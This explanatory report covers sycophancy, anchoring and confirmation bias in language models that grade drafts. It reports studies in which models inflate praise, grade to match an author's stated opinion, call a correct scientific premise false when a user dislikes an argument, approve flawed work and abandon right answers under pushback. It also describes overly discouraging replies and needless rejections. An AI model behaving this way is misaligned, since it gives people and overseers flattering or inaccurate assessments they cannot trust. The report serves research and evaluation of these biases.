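# Sycophancy, anchoring and confirmation bias in language models that review and grade drafts

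## What a reviewing model does and how its grade can be biased

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. It can assess an essay, a computer program, a scientific paper or another model's answer, and return a grade, a list of faults, or a decision to accept or reject. A model used this way is a reviewer model, and the work it assesses is the draft, whether a person or a machine produced it. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

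*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists grader, critic, verifier and reward model among the roles of a reviewing model. A reward model scores outputs so that another model can learn from the scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that one model now checks another in code review, content moderation and compliance review because machines produce work much faster than people can check it.

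A grade is useful only to the extent that it depends on the draft, but a reviewing model also receives text around the draft, and that text can change the grade. Sycophancy is a shift towards what the author or user seems to want or believe. Anchoring is a shift towards a number the model saw beforehand. Confirmation bias is reading the draft in a way that supports an existing view of it, whether the model formed that view itself or someone else supplied it.

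### What goes in and what comes out

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a review as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation (grade one item alone, compare two, or rank a list), the criteria, the item itself and, optionally, reference material such as an example of a good answer. The function returns a result, an explanation of it and feedback for improving the work. The criteria are often written as a rubric, which states what earns or loses marks.

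In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the reviewing model receives a task, a response and a rubric, then writes feedback and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 4. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the model receives one rubric item per call, writes an explanation, and then marks the item as met or not met. For German law exams, *BenGER* (2026) supplies the task, a reference solution and the candidate's answer, and converts a raw score out of 100 to the 0–18 scale of German legal grading. The reviewer is not told who or what wrote the answer, which removes one source of bias.

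In other set-ups the verdict decides what happens next. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a coding system in which one model builds an application in stages and a second model clicks through the running program, as a user would, and grades each stage. A stage that scores below the minimum on any criterion fails, and the builder gets a critique to work from. If the reviewer in such a loop makes a mistake, it either lets a bug through or sends working code back for repair.

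Gu and colleagues formally define the model's input as the draft combined with its context, which is typically a prompt template and sometimes the earlier conversation as well. The model generates its evaluation as a continuation of this whole input, so a remark such as "I worked hard on this" can influence the grade, just as the text of the essay can. An instruction to grade only the essay is also part of that input, and it may or may not have the intended effect.

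### The same draft in two contexts

The direct way to find out whether context moves a grade is a matched pair: the same draft, reviewed twice, with one feature of the context changed. Write *g* for the grade, *d* for the draft, and *k*₀ and *k*₁ for the two contexts. The bias is then the difference in expected grade:

*b* = E[*g* | *d*, *k*₁] − E[*g* | *d*, *k*₀]

The definition uses an expected grade because models usually generate text with some randomness. The same draft can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, so a single pair of grades proves little. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) define their effect the same way, as the mean score of fixed texts with a note about an earlier review minus the mean score without it. They ran each prompt 100 times at each of four randomness settings.

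A non-zero *b* is not always an error, because the context sometimes contains real information about the draft. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, give the example of a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis, which is not sycophancy. Likewise, a programmer's note that the test suite passed is evidence if it is true, and a reviewer should take it into account. To treat any change in the grade as bias, the experimenter therefore has to choose a cue that carries no information about quality, or assign cues to drafts at random, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did with their earlier scores.

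The "one feature" condition is harder to meet than it looks. For example, "This is a second attempt; the first scored 2 out of 5" adds both a number and a history of failure. If the grade drops, we can't tell from comparing the pair which of the two caused it.

### Sycophancy

In a matched pair for sycophancy, the two prompts differ in what the author seems to want or think. One might include "I'm really proud of this essay", while the other has no such comment or says "I don't think this essay is any good". Sycophancy can raise or lower a grade. The model may agree with an author who criticizes their own sound work, which is still sycophancy even though it looks like strict grading.

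Researchers disagree about how broadly to define sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them into eight categories. These combine what the model responds to (a verifiable position, a subjective position, the user's traits or the user's emotions) with whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Forty-four papers cover models that openly abandon a right answer on a checkable fact for the user's wrong one. Twelve cover open praise of the user's abilities or work, which includes inflated verdicts on submitted writing. Only one covers a model that lowers its standards without saying so, as a reviewing model could do by raising a grade half a mark with no flattery in the comments.

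The same team asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. While 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less on what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 means perfect consistency, although the average over all 106 was very stable at 0.960. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on a range from −3 to +3, while deference through tone or the avoidance of criticism scored 0.21, close to neutral. Because of this disagreement, tests can rank the same model in opposite ways. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which tests for social validation in advice, ranked Gemini the least.

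*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) raises a more basic objection that "sycophancy" describes behaviour meant to win human approval, yet none of the measures it reviews recorded how people perceive the output. It recommends more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when human perceptions have not been measured. The objection has some force for reviewer models, since a model grading another model's draft may have no one to please. Defining sycophancy by matched pairs avoids most of this problem, because the definition requires only that the verdict move towards an apparent wish, with or without a motive. Ye and colleagues also treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and leave intent aside.

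How much of this persists in recent models depends on how the user asks. Botas and colleagues tested 18 models in 2026 on 349 factual propositions and measured how far a model's expressed support moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's belief does (on a log-odds scale, where shifts near certainty count for more). In ordinary conversation, the current flagship models ranged from about zero, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to 28, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the flagships scored between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. The study tested factual claims, not drafts, so the figures do not carry over directly to grading. But a request to grade a draft is also a task, so a low score in conversation is only weak reassurance about how a model will grade.

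### Anchoring and confirmation bias

The idea of anchoring comes from psychological research on how people make estimates. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a well-known experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they see and adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman thought such shortcuts save effort and mostly work, but cause systematic errors.

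For a reviewer model, the anchor might be a score from an earlier round, another grader's mark, or a figure in the file's metadata. A matched-pair test has the model grade two versions of the same draft that differ only in this number, such as "previous score: 3" and "previous score: 9". If the model is anchoring, it should give a lower grade to the version with the lower number. A random number makes a cleaner test than a real mark, because an honest earlier mark contains information about the draft.

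Confirmation bias is harder to define precisely. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological evidence, uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief, expectation or hypothesis a person already holds. Much of the research goes back to Peter Wason, who in 1960 told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to work it out by proposing other triples. Many proposed only triples that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and never learned that the rule was "increasing numbers".

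Both halves of Nickerson's definition apply to reviewer models. A model that only reads an essay can interpret a vague paragraph generously or ungenerously. A model that can run a program also chooses what to test, and it may test only the cases that the author says work. The matched pair for this bias varies the description of the draft. One prompt says "this version handles all edge cases", and the other gives no description or says "this version was written in a hurry". The first description favours the draft and the second counts against it, so the grade can again move either way. The description may also come from the reviewer itself, because a prompt that asks for a critique before the score makes the model score the draft after writing text that already favours the draft or counts against it.

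The three biases overlap in practice. If an author writes "this proof is sound", a reviewer may defer to the author's belief, which is sycophancy, and may also read the proof expecting it to be sound and miss a gap, which is confirmation bias. Adding "worth at least 9 out of 10" introduces an anchor as well. The final grade alone doesn't show which bias affected it. An experimenter can attribute the same sentence to someone with no stake in the outcome, which should weaken sycophancy more than confirmation bias. The experimenter can also ask for a list of faults along with the grade. If the grade rises even though the gap is listed, sycophancy is the likelier explanation; if the gap is no longer listed, confirmation bias is. Neither check is conclusive, because some reviewers find faults and still pass the draft when no author has asked them to.

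### Harsh and lenient reviewers

In early runs of the coding system at Anthropic, for example, the engineer who built it watched Claude identify real problems in an application, reason that they were minor, and approve the work. The engineer had to change the reviewer's instructions several times before the grading looked reasonable. The post attributes the leniency to a general tendency of language models to grade machine-written output generously. This is an engineer's observation, without a count of cases. The model that built the application also assessed its own work before each hand-over, so the reviewer may have had access to a favourable account of it.

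Judging whether a reviewer is lenient requires a reference grade, which is the grade a draft deserves by some outside standard. That standard can be the marks of trained human raters, the result of a test suite, or defects that an experimenter planted. Severity is the average difference between a reviewer's grades and the reference grades. A reviewer is harsh if its grades are lower than the reference grades on average, and lenient if they are higher.

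A reviewer's severity and bias are separate quantities, and they can offset each other. Suppose a set of essays deserves an average grade of 70, and a reviewer gives them an average of 62 with no cue and 71 when the authors say they are proud of their work. The cue creates a large bias of 9 points, but it also brings the average to within a point of the correct grade. Someone who checked only the average on essays with proud authors would find nothing wrong. If they then removed the cue, the reviewer would grade students 8 points too harshly on average.

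A model that accepts or rejects drafts can make two kinds of error, false acceptance (passing a faulty draft) and false rejection (failing a sound one). Chen and colleagues measured both in five reviewer models that judged restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. The experimenters made each recommendation either correct or wrong on exactly one criterion. When only the evidence was attached, the models caught 99% of the wrong recommendations but also rejected between 22% and 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest correct recommendations, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected the most.

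These reviewers were harsh without a plea, score or account to influence them, but the set-up was not neutral. The instructions warned the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and the review excerpts they were given as evidence did not show which restaurant each one described. When the experimenters added that label, the rate fell from 58% to 25% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 37% to 5% for Google's Gemma-3-27B. Much of the harshness therefore came from the models not knowing which restaurant each excerpt was about. Essay graders, covered in a later section, also differ in severity when they all read the same essays.

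### Telling skill from strictness

A reviewer that rejects more drafts will usually catch more faults but also fail more sound work. Accuracy combines the two effects in one number. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates them.

Suppose each draft presents the reviewer with some amount of apparent fault, *x*. Among sound drafts *x* follows a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and among faulty drafts it follows a curve of the same width centred on +d′/2, with the standard deviation as the unit. The reviewer rejects whenever *x* exceeds a threshold *c*. Let H be the share of faulty drafts that it rejects and F the share of sound drafts that it rejects, and let z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The model then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding them,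 yields

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The first quantity, d′, is discrimination, or how far apart sound and faulty drafts look to the reviewer. The second, c, is the criterion, or how much apparent fault the reviewer needs before it rejects a draft. Rejection counts as the "yes" response here, so positive c is lenient and negative c is harsh. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to models that decide whether to act, where positive c means reluctance to act.

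An invented example shows what the two numbers add. Reviewers A and B each read 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts rejected | 60 | 90 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 10 | 40 |
| False acceptances | 40 | 10 |
| False rejections | 10 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 50 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.51 |

For A, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d′ is 1.53 and c is +0.51. For B, the z-values are 1.28 and −0.25, so d′ is again 1.53 but c is −0.51. Both reviewers are right 75% of the time and tell good work from bad equally well. They differ only in where they set the threshold for finding fault, and most of B's mistakes are false alarms about people who did nothing wrong.

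A and B tie only because the drafts are evenly split between sound and faulty. If 900 of 1,000 drafts were sound and the error rates stayed the same, A would make 130 mistakes (passing 40 faulty drafts and rejecting 90 sound ones) and B would make 370. If 900 were faulty instead, A would make 370 mistakes and B would make 130. A reviewer's accuracy on a test set that is half faulty may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on real submissions.

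The remedies also differ. Poor discrimination calls for a better reviewer or better evidence, while a misplaced criterion calls for changing how much fault the reviewer requires before it rejects a draft. Chen and colleagues found a case of the second kind when they attached a written account of the checks behind each recommendation. With unlabelled evidence, accuracy over all five models fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one. Discrimination did not fall (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), but the models became stricter (c went from −0.94 to −1.58). The d′ values need caution because the models rejected nearly every faulty recommendation. Since z is infinite at 100%, a standard correction for extreme rates supplies a finite number, and near that ceiling d′ depends heavily on the correction.

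Whether extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Chen and colleagues worked this out for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong. A detailed account of the checks removed about 7 false acceptances and added about 105 false rejections, so it would be worthwhile only if passing a faulty draft does at least fifteen times as much harm as failing a sound one.

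## Feedback that follows the author's opinion of the draft

In early tests of sycophancy, researchers mostly had a user state a view, for example on politics, and checked whether the model's answer matched it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether something similar happens when a user asks for comments on a piece of writing. The five assistants they tested were Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

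### The same text, liked and disliked

The experiment used solutions to maths problems, 300 short arguments and 400 poems. GPT-3.5 wrote the arguments, with instructions to hide a logical error, such as a false dilemma, in each one. The two GPT models and the two Claude models each wrote 100 of the poems.

The researchers first asked each assistant to comment on a text, using a request that gave no opinion of it. They then repeated the request with one sentence added. Some of these sentences suggested that the user favoured the text ("I really like the argument" or "I wrote the argument"), and others suggested the opposite ("I really dislike the argument" or "I did not write the argument"). Each altered request forms a matched pair with the plain request for the same text.

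GPT-4 then read two comments on the same text, one from the plain request and one from the altered request, and picked the more positive. Sharma and colleagues call the result feedback positivity: the share of texts for which the added sentence produced the more positive comment. A sentence with no influence should score about 50%, because GPT-4 has to choose between two comments that differ only by chance. The overall measure is a difference, averaged over the three kinds of text:

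feedback sycophancy = positivity when the user favours the text − positivity when the user disfavours it

If "I like it" scored 85% and "I dislike it" scored 25%, for example, feedback sycophancy would be 60 percentage points.

The comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. This happened with poems and also with maths solutions, whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

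In one published example, the user's opinion of an argument changed even Claude 2's assessment of a scientific fact. The argument was that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains a mixture of all visible colours, some of which the atmosphere scatters. Claude 2 called the argument strong and its key premise accurate when the user liked it, but when the user disliked it, Claude 2 claimed that the premise was flawed and that sunlight does not contain a true mix of wavelengths. The premise is correct, so the harsher review reported a scientific error that did not exist.

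The effect of stated dislike matters just as much for grading. An author who says "I don't think this is any good" gives the model the same kind of cue as the user who disliked the argument, and can expect a harsher review of the same text. Sharma and colleagues did not test exactly this case, since they used "I wrote it" and "I dislike it" in separate prompts. The two cues might partly cancel out when combined. If they don't, modest or anxious authors will get lower marks than confident ones for the same work.

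The experiment has some limits as evidence about grades. Feedback positivity measures how often a comment was more positive, but not by how much, so one warmer adjective in every comment would give a score of 100%. The experiment also compares comments with the assistant's own neutral comment rather than a reference grade, so the results show bias but not severity.

Someone who dislikes an argument may want help finding its weaknesses. That could justify spending more of the comment on them, but not calling a true premise false. The user's opinion also gave no information about quality in this study, because the researchers attached the same sentences to good and bad texts.

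An opinion also differs from a factual claim about the draft, such as "this program handles empty input", which a reviewer can check. A later section covers such claims. Persuasive wording inside the draft can also affect grades. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that it raised the scores of wrong maths solutions with all 14 models they tested as graders.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

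In April 2025 the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

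OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much attention to short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training in more detail. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and added fresher data.

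Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs data had probably made things worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Since several things changed at once, it's unclear from this episode how much the thumbs data contributed.

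OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

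The user trial measured what people liked. If people like being agreed with, such a trial will give a sycophantic model a good score for the same reason that the thumbs-up signal rewards the model in training, and so it can miss the fault it should catch. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when user trials look good.

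OpenAI says that the update went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes the model as endorsing harmful statements. A model that validates whatever users tell it is a poor judge of their plans. But neither of OpenAI's accounts gives an example of a business idea or an essay that the model overrated, or a count of such cases. The episode is better evidence of how a model can become sycophantic than of how much sycophancy affects grades.

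### Deserved and excessive praise

Some work deserves praise, so praise alone doesn't show that a verdict is inflated. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore measure how far a model's praise exceeds what the occasion warrants. Each test case consists of a persona (who the user is), a contribution from that user, and the model's reply.

The method has three steps. First, a language model goes through the reply sentence by sentence, marks any praise of the user or the user's work, and rates its intensity. The sum of these ratings is the observed praise, *P*. Second, the researchers estimate the warranted praise, *W*, from the quality of the contribution, *V*, and the quality that one would expect from this persona, *E*. Both run from 0 to 1, and

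*W* = α · σ(β₀ + β₁(*V* − *E*))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α sets the scale. Third, excess praise is whatever lies above the warranted amount:

*X* = max(0, *P* − *W*)

Suppose a child and an engineer both solve an easy sum correctly, so that *V* is 1 for both. If *E* is 0.2 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the child has exceeded expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by 0.05. "Great work!" may therefore suit the child but be excessive for the engineer. The full method makes this calculation separately for praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and combines the results.

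To set the measure's parameters, two of the researchers read 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and marked the praise in each as warranted or excessive. On labels it had not seen, the measure had an AUROC of 0.919 (0.5 is chance), which means that it scored a reply with excessive praise higher than one with warranted praise about 92% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 0.700 when asked directly to judge the same replies. Two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing of the method also labelled replies, and the measure reached 0.843 against their labels. The teachers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.581, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the point at which praise becomes excessive is partly a matter of opinion.

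The full test has 13,200 cases. Three of the six subject areas, school arithmetic, chemistry and economics, have an answer key. The other three are moral reasoning and two kinds of impressive-sounding nonsense, philosophical and corporate. In half of the cases the model saw only the contribution, and in the other half the user added "What do you think?" The table gives the share of replies with excessive praise.

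| Model | All cases | Contribution alone | With "What do you think?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.0% | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.3% | 29.1% | 35.6% |

The overall figure for GPT-5.4 looks wrong. The two conditions are the same size, so the overall figure should be midway between the figures for each condition, as it is for the other three models. That would make it about 11%. The order of the top two models is uncertain in any case, because in the replies that people labelled, excessive praise was slightly more common from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (18.6%) than from GPT-5.4 (17.0%).

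Excessive praise varied more between subjects than between the two best models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of chemistry replies and 1.3% of economics replies, but in 41.9% of replies on moral reasoning. The rate on moral reasoning was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. When a persona offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as poetic and contemplative. Essays and arguments, like moral reasoning questions, have no answer key, so they are probably closer to those cases than to chemistry.

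Most of the excessive praise was for the user's work, and the most common form was calling an ordinary contribution insightful or nuanced. If a reviewer's grade reflects that judgment of quality, the grade will be too high. The amount of praise was also a poor guide to how good the contribution was. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 0.43 units of praise in the tenth of cases that warranted the least. It gave 1.87 in the tenth that warranted the most, although the estimated amount warranted was about 200 times higher (8.12 units, compared with 0.04).

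The study can't establish that GPT-5.4 gave the best contributions less than a quarter of the praise they had earned, which is what those last figures mean if taken literally. Its annotators marked praise as warranted or excessive but never as too scarce, so their labels couldn't correct an estimate of warranted praise that was too high. The formula for *X* also gives a reply with too little praise the same score, zero, as one with exactly the right amount, so a reviewer that praised too little would do very well on this test.

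The study also differs from the 2023 experiment in that its users do not say what they think of their own work. Its results therefore show how lenient the models are against a standard, but not whether an author's opinion influences them. The closest comparison to a matched pair is between prompts with and without a question asking what the model thinks. The question contains no opinion, yet all four models gave excessive praise more often when it was included. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the model may take the question as a request for reassurance. Every reviewer model is asked for an evaluation, but an instruction to apply a rubric may not have the same effect as a casual question from the author.

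### Less praise is not always less bias

One remedy is to tell the model not to flatter. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tests two such instructions alongside other remedies. It uses a score based on the positivity measure of Sharma and colleagues, and treats a lower score as better. Averaged over maths solutions, arguments and poems, the score for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 49.4 to 25.3 with the first instruction and to 34.9 with the second. For another model, it fell from 42.2 to 29.1 with the first and to 21.4 with the second.

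These drops do not show that the feedback became fairer. A model's positivity might be 80% when the user likes the text and 30% when the user dislikes it. If an instruction to be critical lowers these figures to 55% and 5%, average positivity falls by 25 points, but the gap stays at 50 points, so the user's opinion matters as much as before. A tester has to report the gap to show whether a remedy reduces sycophancy, and also needs reference grades to show whether it makes the reviewer too harsh.

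Developers have begun to watch for this trade-off. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic says that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, have slightly increased. Measuring sycophancy alone would not have shown this increase. The assessment covers the model's general behaviour, not how it grades drafts.

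### Where the tendency comes from

The usual explanation is the way developers train assistants. A model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection (pre-training), then learns to imitate good replies to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). In a later stage, people or other models compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies like the chosen ones. If the people making the comparisons tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the assistant will learn to agree.

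Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer replies that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons between two replies from a dataset that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better written. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from those features, and it was right for 71.3% of new pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but its effect was mild, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

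The team also tracked Claude 2 during reinforcement learning and found that its feedback became more sycophantic. This is the most direct evidence that the last stages of training affect how a model comments on drafts. But the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier stages had probably contributed too.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the earlier stages directly. They used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion), three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They ran three tests on each copy to measure how often it gave up a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and how often it validated the user or avoided direct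 guidance when giving advice.

Sycophancy was mostly in place before preference training began. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the advice test, the big increase came during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 3, for example, went from 52.9% after pre-training to 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training.

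Tülu 3 scored 84.8% on the opinion test before preference training and 92.0% after it. The earlier score is 92% of the later one, but this ratio slightly overstates how much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, because a neutral model would side with the user half the time and score 50%. Measured from 50%, the earlier copy had 83% of the later copy's sycophancy. Most of the sycophancy was therefore already present, but preference training added a noticeable amount.

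To examine the training data, Yang and colleagues first found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers in each model. They checked that strengthening it generally made the model more sycophantic, though in OLMo 3 the effect on open-ended replies was very small. Then they measured how strongly samples of the training data produced the pattern. The supervised fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly as the preference training examples, and were 7 to 43 times as numerous. However, in the preference data for all three models, the replies marked as better produced the pattern more strongly on average than the rejected ones, which fits the older explanation.

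The study's models are much smaller than those most people use, and none of its three tests involves commenting on a draft. Other models that had been through preference training wrote a good part of the fine-tuning examples, so people's liking for agreement may have entered the data indirectly. The study is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models, but it doesn't show whether that training makes a sycophantic model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues saw feedback sycophancy grow during the training of Claude 2, and OpenAI believes that something similar happened with GPT-4o. A model without preference training may still follow the author's opinion, so it needs the same matched-pair test as any other reviewer model.

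### Encouraging words and honest grades

One could argue that a model should encourage beginners, as teachers do for good reasons. Vennemeyer and colleagues partly agree. They cite psychological research in which praise increased people's motivation and persistence, and other research in which it undermined motivation. They also note that a system for children may reasonably be more encouraging than one for professionals. They did not measure how praise affected anyone, so their results can't show how much of it a learner should get.

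The objection is much weaker for grades. In the formula for warranted praise, the praise, *W*, depends on who wrote the contribution, but the quality of the contribution, *V*, does not. A reviewer can therefore give a child and a professor the same mark for the same solution and still congratulate only the child. If the child also gets a higher mark, a teacher can no longer tell from the mark what the child can do. Similarly, when an author runs down a sound essay, the reviewer can comment gently, but the author's low opinion is no reason to take marks off.

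Choosing which faults to mention is a harder case. A list of twenty problems may discourage a beginner who could usefully work on three, so leaving some out can be good teaching. This becomes a grading error if the reviewer also ignores those faults in the mark or tells the student there are no other faults. One way to prevent this is to have the model first record every fault and settle the grade without seeing the author's remarks about the draft, and only then write to the author.

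A matched-pair test can distinguish a friendlier tone from a higher opinion of the text by recording the grade and the faults separately from the wording of the comment. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 judged only which of two comments was more positive, so both would have counted in the same way.

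## Verdicts withdrawn when the author objects

An author who disagrees with a review may point out something the reviewer missed or simply insist that the reviewer is wrong. In the feedback experiments described above, the user gave an opinion before the model wrote its review. Here the model has already given its verdict, and the question is whether it changes that verdict for a good reason.

### The same disagreement in two settings

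Kim and Khashabi (2025) note in *Challenging the Evaluator* that language models often abandon right answers when a user disputes them, yet developers use the same models, apparently with success, to judge between competing answers. Both tasks require choosing the better of two answers, so Kim and Khashabi gave models the same disagreement both as a user's objection and as a pair of answers to judge.

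The task was answering multiple-choice questions, not reviewing drafts. Eight models answered 300 questions from each of five public collections, which covered common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, the researchers then selected between 328 and 594 questions on which another model had given a different answer. The model under test was right on roughly half of these questions, and the other model was right on the rest.

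In the side-by-side version, the model received the question, its own earlier answer and the rival answer in a single prompt, and chose the more accurate one. In the conversational version, the rival answer arrived as the user's next message, in one of six wordings. Three were impersonal and contained the rival's full reasoning, about half of it, or only the letter of its answer. The other three sounded like an ordinary user:

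- "Are you sure? I think the answer is C."
- "The answer should be C."
- A short remark about the first point where the two lines of reasoning diverged, without the letter.

The measure is the share of cases in which the model adopts the challenge, split by whether it was right to begin with:

*F*_c = P(final answer = challenge | first answer right)

*F*_i = P(final answer = challenge | first answer wrong)

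Since the rival was always right when the model was wrong, *F*_i counts the errors the model corrected and *F*_c counts the right answers it gave up. The table gives each model's *F*_c as a percentage, with the averages of both measures at the bottom.

| Model | Side by side | Full reasoning | Half the reasoning | Letter only | "Are you sure?" | Point of divergence | "The answer should be" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
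| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.3 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 3.0 | 27.0 | 38.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 35.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 19.2 | 29.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1 | 66.5 | 57.6 | 16.5 | 40.6 | 14.0 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7 | 26.8 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 61.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 | 80.3 | 62.3 | 34.5 | 88.9 | 59.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 33.6 | 54.6 | 44.0 | 86.6 |
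| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 24.1 | 84.0 | 64.2 | 96.6 |
| Average, right answers given up | 31.1 | 45.2 | 34.3 | 16.4 | 42.5 | 38.1 | 75.7 |
| Average, wrong answers corrected | 55.7 | 66.4 | 51.9 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 92.9 |

When the objection included the full reasoning, seven of the eight models gave up right answers more often in conversation than when judging the two answers side by side. The gap was largest for the Llama models and small enough to be due to chance for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o mini gave up right answers more often side by side, so asking for a side-by-side judgment doesn't protect every model.

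Models generally adopted a challenger's answer more often when the challenge contained more reasoning, even if that answer was wrong. Their decisions were also related to the quality of the arguments, not only their length. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored both arguments in 319 of the pairs for quality on a 25-point scale. Where a model had changed its answer, the rival's argument scored 0.89 points higher on average, and where it had kept its answer, its own argument scored 2.58 points higher.

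The most effective challenge, "The answer should be C", gave no reason, and it made models give up three quarters of their right answers. Not all of this is necessarily sycophancy, because someone who states flatly what the answer should be may have the answer key. The same ambiguity arises in grading, where "This should be a B" could be a teacher's instruction or a student's request, and a model that isn't told who is speaking has to guess.

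### How often the reviewer was right at first

Kim and Khashabi measured how much each kind of challenge helped by subtracting the right answers that models gave up from the wrong answers they corrected. The difference was 24.6 points when the two answers were presented side by side, 21.1 when the challenge gave full reasoning, and 17.1 when it was "The answer should be C". They recommend correcting a model by opening a new session and presenting the dispute as an evaluation.

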